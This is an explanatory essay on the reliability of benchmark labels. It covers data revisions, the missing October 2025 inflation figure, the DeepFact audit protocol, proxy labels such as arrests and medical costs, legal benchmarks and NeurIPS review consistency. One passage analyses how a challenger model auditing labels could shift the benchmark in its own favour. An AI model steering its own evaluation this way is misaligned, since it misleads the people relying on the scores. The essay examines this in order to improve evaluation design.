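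A statistic may also change after its first release. Croushore (2025), in *Improving Forecasts in Real Time*, asks which value a researcher should treat as the outcome. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that economic growth will exceed 2%. If the first estimate is 2.1%, the model's squared error is 0.04, but if the agency later revises growth to 1.9%, the error rises to 0.64. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) handles this by keeping the history of first releases separate from that of later revisions. The question should specify which figure counts, because a trader who has to react on the day of publication needs forecasts of the first release, while a historian of the economy would prefer the revised one.

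### The missing inflation figure for October 2025

Sometimes the named source publishes nothing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October 2025 prices because the US government was shut down from October 1 to November 12, according to the agency's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. It never issued an October report, and its tables show a dash for that month. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, calls the missing values historically unprecedented.

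The gap affected benchmarks. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which uses 2,226 dated facts to test whether models can identify where their knowledge ends, has no October 2025 values for inflation or unemployment. Of the 100 questions that the expert checked for Bosse and colleagues, three had no valid answer, one of them because the shutdown had stopped data collection. That question may or may not have been about the inflation figure. The automated system detected only one of the three. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

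Polymarket had a question on inflation in the 12 months to October, which was supposed to be settled by the agency's October report. According to a copy of the market's records on Struct, traders were later paying 99.9 cents for shares worth a dollar if the answer was 3.0%. That was the published figure for September, so the traders evidently expected the platform to reuse it. ForecastBench draws on both Polymarket and FRED, so the missing October figure could have affected its questions, although this does not show that any of them depended on it.

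Question writers have since dealt with the problem in different ways. Under Polymarket's rules for November, the latest earlier month would count if no figure came out by the next scheduled report. Robinhood's *CPI in October*, a contract on the October 2026 figure, allows up to six months after the end of a shutdown for the number to appear. Researchers can also use an estimate. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025) describes filling the October gap with the bank's own model. This is reasonable for an input to further forecasts, but the estimate would be a poor benchmark label because systems would earn points for agreeing with another forecaster. Annulling the question is usually better, since reusing September's figure rewards a forecaster for predicting a different month's number.

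The gap also affected later months' figures. To calculate November's index, the agency carried September's prices forward to October, except for rents, where it used April's. It acknowledges that this can understate inflation when prices are rising, and it expected the effect on rents to last until April 2026. A question about what the agency will publish for those months still has a definite answer, but the published figure is weaker evidence of how fast prices rose.

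### Audit-then-score

Unlike forecasts, scientific claims have no set date when the answer is due. A new study may overturn a claim at any time, or an expert may have missed an old one. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a benchmark's labels stay open to challenge. An Amazon article, *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, describes the idea for general readers.

One benchmark consists of claims from long AI-written research reports, and a system has to decide whether the scientific literature supports each one. Experts provide the first labels and justify them in writing. When a system under test disagrees with a label, it becomes a challenger and submits its own verdict, evidence and reasoning. An auditor, either a human expert or a trusted AI agent, compares the two justifications. If the challenger's is stronger, the auditor changes the label, and the benchmark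 gets a new version number. The challenger is scored only after this process, against the revised labels.

Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to judge claims from reports in their own fields. The set included 143 claims with known answers, most of them real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly. They then audited three increasingly capable AI systems, one per round, and the accuracy of the labels rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

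The results of the first audit round show where the gain came from.

| Specialist's first verdict | AI system's verdict | Claims | Label right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

When the specialist was initially right and the system was wrong, the system misled the specialist in 4 of 23 cases, or about one in six. The paper reports this as 2.8% of claims, but that figure also counts claims where the specialist could not have been misled. None of the 16 errors that specialist and system shared was corrected. The protocol relies on disagreements to find errors, so it misses shared ones, as do other audits that rely on models' predictions.

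The known-answer claims are also an unusual sample, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143. A specialist who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, well above the specialists' actual score of 60.8%. The experiment is good evidence that people find planted errors more easily with a machine's help, but weaker evidence that 90.9% of the other labels are right, because only 27% of the claims without planted errors were unsupported.

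The repeated audits took relatively little effort. The whole benchmark took over 400 hours of expert time, and the first labelling used 65.5% of the effort on the test portion. The number of claims needing an expert fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last round.

### Comparing scores and influencing the test

One objection to revising labels, as to correcting any benchmark, is that scores from different dates aren't comparable. With audit-then-score, researchers can mostly solve this by rescoring earlier systems' stored answers against the latest labels.

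Rescoring stored answers against a later day's data doesn't work when the correct answer keeps changing, because it would penalise an agent for failing to predict those changes. *LiveSearch* (2026) tests agents on financial questions whose answers come from live data. When it held the answers from September 14, 2026, fixed, four of those answers failed on September 15 and passed again on September 16.

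LiveSearch also shows that a stable total can be misleading. The researchers scored agents on the same 85 questions on September 14 and 16, each time against that day's answers. DeepSeek gained six correct answers on questions whose answers had changed and lost six on questions whose answers had not. Its total stayed the same although at least 12 verdicts had changed. It is safer to compare two agents on live data by running them at the same time.

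Freezing the labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. Scores stay comparable in the sense that every model takes the same test, but as the answers age, models increasingly get credit for outdated knowledge.

The more serious objection is that a strong model could influence the labels used to score it. Suppose two systems each judge 90 of 100 claims correctly, with errors on different claims, and the benchmark has ten wrong labels on claims that both judged correctly. Each system starts with a score of 80. Suppose also that only System A may challenge labels. If auditors accept challenges at the same rates as in the first round, they accept eight of A's ten correct challenges and about 1.7 of its ten incorrect ones. A's score rises to 89.7, while B's rises to 86.3. The systems are equally accurate, but each incorrect challenge that auditors accept adds a point to A's score and subtracts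 one from B's.

Something similar may have happened in the experiment. The team's own system, DeepFact-Eval, was the challenger in the last two audit rounds, first with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model and then with GPT-5. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, the highest among systems using that model, while the best rival scored 69.1%. SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit round, was the only rival in the final comparison that had a chance to challenge the labels, and it scored 68.8%. The team did not reopen the labels for the other rivals because none beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims.

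A lead of 14 points is probably too large to come from this alone. DeepFact-Eval also did well on SciFact, an older benchmark whose labels it had not influenced, matching 84.6% of them. But that doesn't show how its rivals would have done there, so the true size of the lead is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to a challenger's habits, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. With 944 claims, a challenger could still change 47 verdicts without triggering an audit. Huang and colleagues also plan to leave most future audits to AI agents, which may make the same mistakes as the challenger. A fairer procedure would let every system submit challenges before any system receives a score, hide the challengers' names from the auditor, and score all systems on the same final version. Having experts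 check a random sample of unchallenged verdicts would also help.

### Who owns and maintains a benchmark

All of this takes work, year after year, from someone without a stake in the result. Guha, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, July 2026) that no single institution has the money, expertise and right incentives to do this work for legal AI.

| Owner | Advantages | Obstacles |
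|---|---|---|
| Companies selling legal AI | Money and technical skill | They profit from narrow tasks and flattering samples |
| Law firms buying it | They know how lawyers use the tools | Competing firms prefer to keep results private |
| Academics | Rigorous methods and no product to sell | Little money, limited access to the tools, few rewards for upkeep |
| Courts, bar associations and government agencies | A duty to the public | Too few technical staff and too little funding |

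Academics have little incentive to keep benchmark labels up to date. They can publish a new benchmark as a novel contribution, but they get little credit for testing newer systems on it or making small corrections. Legal answers, however, need updating unusually often. Eviction rules, for instance, can differ between counties and change from year to year. Guha and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where the town doesn't affect whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The contrast is less sharp for conditions defined by an official threshold. A blood pressure of 135/85 counts as hypertension under the American guideline but not under the European one.

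Companies have an incentive to report favorable test results. Paxton AI, a legal software firm, advertised a score above 94% on a test so easy that simple word-counting models get nearly everything right. When academics found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up in 33% of their test queries, the company replied that it had found an error rate of about 10% in its own tests. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't check without seeing the company's.

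Guha and colleagues propose a different arrangement for each level of funding. With a small budget, a funder could pay for narrow benchmarks of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer. A medium budget could support a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the tests and law firms supply money and expertise, though the firms would probably steer it towards their own work. With a large budget, one independent institution could do everything itself and repeat the tests regularly. They model this institution on NIST, the US standards agency, which has tested face recognition systems since 1994 on data it keeps private.

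The article's argument rests on incentives and examples, with no test of whether any of these arrangements keeps labels more accurate. NIST's record shows that a public body can keep an evaluation going for decades, but public funding can stop. Guha and colleagues cite recent government cuts as a reason to doubt that NIST could take on legal AI now, and a lapse in funding left the October 2025 inflation figure blank.

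## Official records used in place of what they record

A police database can be complete and up to date and still be a poor guide to crime, because the police can record only the crimes they learn about. A benchmark that treats arrests as offences, or medical bills as illness, uses proxy labels. Each label may accurately record an arrest or a bill but be wrong about the offence or illness it stands for.

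### A perfect predictor scored against arrest records

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 20% of each group commit one offence each. The police arrest half of the offenders in Group A and a quarter of those in Group B, and they never arrest an innocent person.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Arrests | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Offenders without an arrest | 100 | 150 | 250 |
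| Score of a perfect predictor of offending | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Score of a rule that predicts no arrests | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |

The perfect predictor flags every offender and nobody else, but it scores 87.5% because 250 of the 400 offenders have no arrest and count as false alarms. The score measures only how often offending and arrest agree. Among people without an arrest, the predictor flags 15.8% in Group B and 11.1% in Group A, so an auditor who took arrests as the truth would wrongly conclude that it is biased against Group B.

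The 92.5% score is correct for arrests, since 92.5% of people have none. But the rule makes the same prediction for everyone, and it would score 80% if tested against actual offending. No other rule can beat it on this benchmark. Even if we knew who had offended and which group each person belonged to, the chance of arrest for an offender would be only 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B, so "no arrest" would always be at least as likely to be right as "arrest".

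If a share $\pi$ of people offend and a share $d$ of offences lead to arrest, a perfect predictor of offending has an accuracy of $1-\pi(1-d)$ against arrest records, and a rule that always predicts no arrest has an accuracy of $1-\pi d$. The rule therefore scores higher whenever fewer than half of offences lead to arrest, however common offending is.

Scoring by AUC, which depends only on how a system ranks people, helps only partly. The rule scores 0.50 and the perfect predictor scores 0.93, but a system that ranks Group A's offenders above Group B's scores 0.95. It scores higher because its ranking also reflects which offenders are more likely to be arrested, even though the two groups offend equally.

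Collecting more arrest records would not help, because the errors are systematic. They all record a yes as a no, and they are more common in Group B. In *Bridging the gap*, a review of AI in public-sector decisions, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues point out that proxies often capture an institution's response. Admission to intensive care, for example, depends on free beds as well as on how ill a patient is.

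### How often violent offences lead to arrest

Police have a lot of discretion over drug and traffic offences, and there is ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for them. Researchers therefore often test risk tools on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. To support this choice, they point out that the racial make-up of these arrests roughly matches how victims describe offenders in surveys.

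*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and each person was either Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Counting arrests in these data would therefore understate Black offenders' share of the incidents, whereas the usual worry is that arrest records overstate it.

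Much of the gap comes from where the incidents happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, with little difference between Black and White offenders in either place. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. A risk tool trained on arrests across the state would tend to underestimate reoffending among people like those in Memphis, just as the arrest records understate offending in Group B. It would also underestimate the risk of crimes that rarely end in arrest. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 29% of rapes, compared with 63% of aggravated assaults.

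All these rates leave out crimes the police never heard about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to the national survey that Fogliato and colleagues cite. If the police made an arrest in half of the reported cases, about a fifth of violent offences led to arrest. That is well below the point at which a rule that predicts no arrests beats a perfect predictor.

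The match between arrests and victim surveys holds only on average, and the average conceals differences as large as the one between Memphis and Nashville, so the match does not make the labels reliable. Some of those differences may come from record-keeping, since some police forces may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the role of race with a regression, but the direction of the association changed with the mix of incidents. Benchmark makers therefore have no single correction factor for race to apply.

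### COMPAS and other pretrial data

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's data then became a standard benchmark for methods meant to make algorithms fairer. The false positive rate counts everyone without a new arrest as not having reoffended, so it has the same weakness as the audit of Groups A and B.

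Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, find errors in every part of pretrial datasets like this one. The outcomes are usually rearrest and failure to appear in court, but the main concerns that US courts accept as grounds for pretrial detention are flight and violent crime. Many people miss a court date because they have to work or have no transport, not because they have fled. Race data are also unreliable. In one study, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had designated as Black. The inputs include past arrests, which carry the same errors as the labels. The datasets also lack outcomes for people whom a judge kept in jail, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

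Some faults in the COMPAS data are plain mistakes. ProPublica followed people for two years, so some rearrests happened after the original case had closed, when a pretrial score no longer applied. It also excluded people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had been rearrested, which inflated the rearrest rate. Suppose 1,000 people are followed for two full years and 350 are rearrested. Another 400 entered later, and 100 of them have already been rearrested. Keeping those 100 and dropping the other 300 raises the apparent rate from 35% to 41%.

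Even with correct labels, a system's score would not fully reflect what happens in court. Judges can usually ignore risk scores, and some studies suggest they depart from them more often for Black defendants. Jurisdictions also choose their own thresholds. One study found that the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, another widely used tool, advise against ever using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, used it that way after adopting it in 2015.

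Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using criminal-justice data as a generic test of new fairness methods, and that reviewers should encourage well-designed simulations instead. They ask whether benchmarks for systems like criminal justice can exist "in a beneficial and ethical way", and leave the question open. They take the criteria of relevance and solvability from a 2010 bioinformatics paper, and most of their objections concern relevance.

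The evidence supports their advice better than it supports the broader doubt. Researchers know who offended in a simulation, so they can test whether a method does what its designer claims, but not whether the method would improve any court. A benchmark can measure how well a system predicts rearrest, but because judges have discretion, its results alone can't show that bail decisions will be fair. The unobserved offences are a harder problem, because nobody has a list of everyone who offended.

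### Health costs in place of illness

Illness is easier to check than crime because doctors examine patients and laboratories test their blood. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such checks to examine a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

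The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues linked its scores to the later costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs had to underestimate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to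 care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may all contribute to this cost gap.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
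|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the one trained on total costs is the best at finding costs and the worst at finding illness. A benchmark with cost labels would therefore rank the three in exactly the wrong order for a programme meant to help the sickest. The industry usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted costs, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared the ten most widely used.

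In another calculation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, information that is not available to any model in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

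The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Keeping the inputs and training method the same but using a new label that combined predicted health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Counts of chronic conditions also come from records, though. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health is larger than the measured one.

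### When more inputs make a risk score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a risk model every available input can do harm when the model learns from a proxy label. Builders of risk scores often take this "kitchen sink" approach, reasoning that the model can learn to ignore uninformative inputs.

Consider two people with two arrests each last year. One lives where half of offences lead to arrest, the other where only a quarter do. The second person has probably committed more offences, because it takes more of them to build up the same record. Suppose that people's yearly offending rates follow the same exponential distribution in both places, with an average of one offence a year, that each person's rate stays constant, and that offences happen at random. A person with $k$ arrests last year, living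 where a share $d$ of offences lead to arrest, can then be expected to commit

$$\frac{1+k}{1+d}$$

offences next year. That is 2.0 for the person in the first neighbourhood and 2.4 for the person in the second. But expected arrests are $d$ times as many, or 1.0 and 0.6. A model that knows the neighbourhood and learns from arrests will rate the first person as the higher risk, correctly for arrest and wrongly for offending. A model that knows only the number of past arrests will rate the two equally, which is closer to the truth.

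Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $X$ the basic inputs and $Z$ the extra one. Let $\hat Y_X$ and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best predictions of the *proxy* without and with the extra input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big]\;\ge\;-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},\,Y\mid X)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the larger model's extra error in predicting the true outcome. If, among people with the same basic inputs, the larger model's predictions tend to be higher for those with lower true outcomes, the covariance is negative and the larger model is worse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more inputs are generally better, which is the usual advice.

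Nobody can calculate this covariance without the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a "high-policing" district. Since actual reoffending was unknown, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district was better if people arrested in high-policing districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the model with it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The data don't show which is true. The researchers identified high-policing districts by their disproportionate number of arrests, which could also reflect more crime.

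The health data include a measure of illness, so models trained to predict cost can be tested against it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two such models on a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and more Black patients. Cost was still a poor label, but leaving out the inputs most closely tied to spending reduced the harm from using it.

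### Repairs and what they assume

How much a proxy label can be improved depends on why the construct it stands for was not measured. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as all criminal behaviour, from those that are costly to measure, such as a patient's health needs. For the latter, the best fix is usually to pay for the measurement.

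In medicine this can mean chart review, in which clinicians read a patient's full notes and judge how ill the patient was. Reviewing 50,000 patients would take too long, but a benchmark's makers can review a random sample. With 400 charts, they could estimate a 10% error rate to within about 3 percentage points. They have to assume the notes are complete enough to judge from, which is least likely for people who rarely see a doctor.

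Records from a second institution can serve as a similar check. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff at a child-maltreatment hotline screen calls. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how researchers evaluated it by comparing its risk scores with injuries recorded at a children's hospital. This check depends on the hospital's records not sharing the hotline's errors, but they might share them if, for example, doctors who treat an injured child also call the hotline.

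The same assumption limits the use of several proxies at once. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds for different proxies, such as rearrest and failure to appear. Agreement supports the conclusion only if the proxies go wrong for different reasons. Rearrest and reconviction would be a poor pair, because both miss every offence the police never discovered.

Victim surveys include crimes that nobody reported, but they rely on victims to remember and describe them, and they leave out crimes without a victim to interview. They also can't correct the labels of individual defendants, because a victim's answer does not link the crime to a named person in the benchmark. Surveys of offenders can correct these labels, but Fogliato and colleagues note that they mainly cover young people in a few places, so applying the results to older people elsewhere requires a further assumption.

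A measurement model goes further and describes how the construct produces the record. In the opening example, dividing each group's arrest rate by its chance of arrest per offence recovers the true offending rate:

$$\frac{10\%}{0.5}=\frac{5\%}{0.25}=20\%$$

The same division corrects the benchmark score. The perfect predictor flagged 200 people in Group B, and 50 of them were arrested. If a quarter of offenders get arrested, those 50 arrests imply 200 offenders, so every flag was correct. The correction requires knowing the chance of arrest and assuming that, within a group, offenders the system flags are no more likely to be arrested than those it misses. Real arrest rates vary by city, type of crime and whether the victim knew the offender. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that police data alone are not enough to make the correction.

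When the chance of arrest is unknown, researchers can try a range of values and report how the result changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose all we know about Group B is that between a quarter and a half of offences lead to arrest. The 50 arrests then imply between 100 and 200 offenders. The predictor's true accuracy in Group B is between 90% and 100%, and the true accuracy of the rule that predicts no arrests is between 80% and 90%. For any single value in the range, the predictor does at least as well as the rule, so we can compare the two without knowing their exact scores. These bounds are valid only if the true chance of arrest lies inside the chosen range. A cautious researcher will choose a wide range, and the bounds may then be too wide to rank two similar systems.

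### When the decision concerns the recorded event

Some decisions do depend on the recorded event itself. A hospital's finance office needs to predict next year's costs, whatever the patients' health, and a police station planning its cells needs to predict the number of arrests. A perfect predictor of offending would mislead the station's planners, because they would expect 400 arrests instead of 150. The rule that scored 92.5% would be no better, since it predicts no arrests. The planners need a probability of arrest for each person, here 10% in Group A and 5% in Group B, because these probabilities add up to the right total.

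This reply is sound but limited. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a care programme meant partly to save money. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on other things, such as primary care. Even a manager who cared only about money should therefore have preferred avoidable costs as the label.

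A proxy can also be good enough if only the order of people matters. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that a risk prediction can guide a programme with limited places if it ranks people in the same order as their expected benefit. The cost predictions would have met this condition if cost had understated everyone's illness equally. Because it understated Black patients' illness more, healthier White patients got places ahead of them.

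The same record can suit one decision and not another, even within one court. A court that wants to send text-message reminders has good reason to predict who will miss a hearing, whatever the cause, so failure to appear is the right label. A judge deciding whether to jail someone as a flight risk needs to know who will flee, and most people with that label may have missed their hearing for other reasons, such as work, childcare or a missed bus.

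## When an institution's decision is the correct answer

A conviction is evidence of an offence, but it is also an institutional fact. Once a court convicts a defendant, that person has a criminal record, whether or not they committed the offence. Similarly, a paper is accepted when a conference's programme committee accepts it, and a code change becomes part of a program when the maintainers merge it. If a benchmark's label records only whether the court convicted, the verdict is the correct answer, and the label can be wrong only if someone copied it incorrectly.

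An institution's decision is the correct answer only for a certain period and within a jurisdiction. An appeal court can quash a conviction years later, and a licence to practise law in Ohio does not by itself qualify someone as a lawyer in France. Labels based on such decisions therefore need a date and a place, as do answers that depend on an official definition.

### What an office will do, what its rules require and what it should do

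Suppose a benefits office requires appeals to arrive within 30 days and allows no exceptions. One arrives on day 31, from a claimant who spent the month in hospital. The rules require the office to refuse the appeal, but staff usually overlook a day or two, so the office will probably hear it. Many people would say that the office should hear it, because a deadline that penalises people for being in hospital is a bad one.

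Once the office agrees to hear an appeal, the appeal goes ahead, but that doesn't settle whether the rules allowed it. Similarly, when a football referee awards a goal, the goal counts even if the ball never crossed the line.

Suppose the office receives 1,000 appeals, 100 of them a day or two late, and hears all the late ones. One system has learned to copy the office's practice, and another applies the written deadline. Both systems get the other 900 appeals right.

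| | Copies the practice | Applies the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the office's decisions | 100% | 90% |
| Matches the office's rules | 90% | 100% |

A benchmark with labels from the office's files would rank the first system higher. That order is right for an adviser whose client wants to know if a late appeal is worth posting, but wrong for an auditor checking whether the office follows its rules. Presenting the score as a measure of how well a system understands benefits law would be misleading. Someone drafting a fairer deadline needs neither system, and the files contain no labels for which deadline would be fairer.

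Labels for what the rules require have to come from people who apply those rules carefully. A ruling on appeal is often the best evidence available, but it exists only for cases that somebody appealed. It is also another decision, so its reading of the rules can be disputed. Lawyers write articles arguing that even the highest court, whose rulings are final, misread the law.

### Legal tasks with and without a clear answer

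Some legal tasks are much easier to label than others. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, classify them by how clear the correct answer is and how much of the relevant information a system can observe. When the task is to sort requests for legal help by area of law, the answer is fairly clear and the system can observe most of the relevant information. A court filing has no single correct version, because good lawyers choose different strategies. A verdict will eventually be definite, but the documents may omit much of what determines it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, which makes them the most likely to attract inflated claims.

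Even an easy task can need a court to decide the correct answer. In a 2023 case between Kaiser Aluminum Warrick and US Magnesium, the parties disagreed about how much one of them could black out in the documents it handed over. The court ordered that party to restore the relevant information. Before the order, anyone building a redaction benchmark would have had to choose between two professional opinions.

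In some narrow tasks, the rules give a clear answer and the system has all the information it needs to find it. For example, the US Social Security Administration uses a simple model to find faults in decisions on benefits claims, such as a refusal that fails to address a medical problem the claimant raised. The model needs only the claim and the text of the decision to find this fault. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the reviewing court would almost certainly send such a refusal back on appeal, so its ruling would match what the rules require.

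Most questions about the merits of a claim are less clear-cut. In *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) describe a "murky middle" between frivolous claims and certain winners, where equally competent lawyers disagree for good reasons. They argue that accuracy on these claims gives no information about a system's legal knowledge or reasoning. This is right for a claim that is as likely to win as to lose. It seems too strong for claims that win 70% of the time, since a system that can identify those has learned something. It may have learned how courts tend to behave, though, which can differ from the law they apply.

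Their alternative is to score the explanation instead of the prediction. Good lawyers stand out by finding the best arguments for each side and the factors a court might weigh, so a benchmark could ask for those. This would also avoid a weakness of multiple-choice questions, which a system can answer correctly without identifying the legal principle or applying it to the facts.

But somebody has to grade the explanations. A lawyer can charge over $1,000 an hour, while an ordinary online labeller costs $15 to $30. Language models are cheaper graders, but they tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from the same underlying model. Even simple labels are expensive when the labellers need legal training. For CUAD, a benchmark of contract clauses, volunteers made 13,000 annotations on 500 contracts, and the law students among them first trained for 70 to 100 hours. The organisers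 estimate that paying for the work would have cost over $2 million.

Benchmark makers therefore like to reuse labels that the legal system has already produced. CaseHOLD, for instance, takes its correct answers from the short summaries that judges write when they cite earlier cases. Guha and colleagues point out that many complaints never reach a decision, many decisions come without a published opinion, and obvious cases are less likely to produce a published opinion. Suppose 90% of all disputes are clear and 10% could go either way, while published opinions are split evenly between the two kinds. The best possible accuracy is then 95% on all disputes but 75% on the published ones, so a system that scored 75% on such a benchmark might have no room to improve.

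### Predicting a verdict from text written after it

Kapoor and colleagues report that Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions and found that only 12 did so. In many of the others, the system received the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. Accuracy was much lower in the 12 papers that did predict decisions.

Deleting the verdict from the text doesn't remove every clue to the outcome. *The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on language processing for law, found that judgment prediction was the field's most common task. It points out that the facts used for this task usually come from the court's opinion, and that judges tend to present those facts with the outcome in mind.

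For example, suppose 50 of 100 legal claims fail. The judge's account of the facts mentions late filing in 40 of the failed claims and 5 of the successful ones. A system that predicts failure whenever a text mentions late filing, and success otherwise, is right about 85 of the 100 claims when it uses the judge's account. But the defendants' lawyers had raised late filing whenever they could, in 45 of the failed claims and 35 of the successful ones, so the same system is right about only 60 claims when it uses documents from before the hearing. It does better with the judge's account because judges mentioned lateness mainly when it was going to decide the case, which partly revealed the verdict.

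A benchmark meant to measure prediction should include only documents that existed before the decision. If it is meant to test whether a system can apply a rule to given facts, the judge's account of the facts is a more reasonable input. That account still makes the questions easier than real cases, where a lawyer first has to work out which facts matter.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether separate committees would make the same decisions on the same papers, a check that courts don't normally run on their verdicts. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, an experiment described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

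The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They picked 10% of submissions at random, duplicated each one, and gave the two copies to different reviewers and chairs, who didn't know about the duplication. Each paper's authors knew, and replied to each set of reviews separately. These are the results for the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

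| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so a rerun of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, so the conference's fivefold growth since then did not obviously make its decisions more arbitrary.

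Given these numbers, accuracy is a misleading way to score an AI reviewer. A program that rejects every paper without reading it would match 77.3% of the decisions, slightly more than the 77.0% matched by a second committee of human experts. The experts were still far more useful, because they accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first committee had accepted, and the program would have accepted none.

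The committees agreed less about which papers were best. The first committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the second committees chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen committee would accept a particular paper. Two committees then disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$. If $D$ is the average disagreement over all papers, the irreducible error $R^*$, which is the average of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, must satisfy

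$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}\;\le\;R^*\;\le\;D$$

With $D=0.23$, the irreducible error is between about 13% and 23%, so the best possible system would match somewhere between 77% and 87% of such decisions on average. Decisions from only two committees per paper are not enough to narrow this range.

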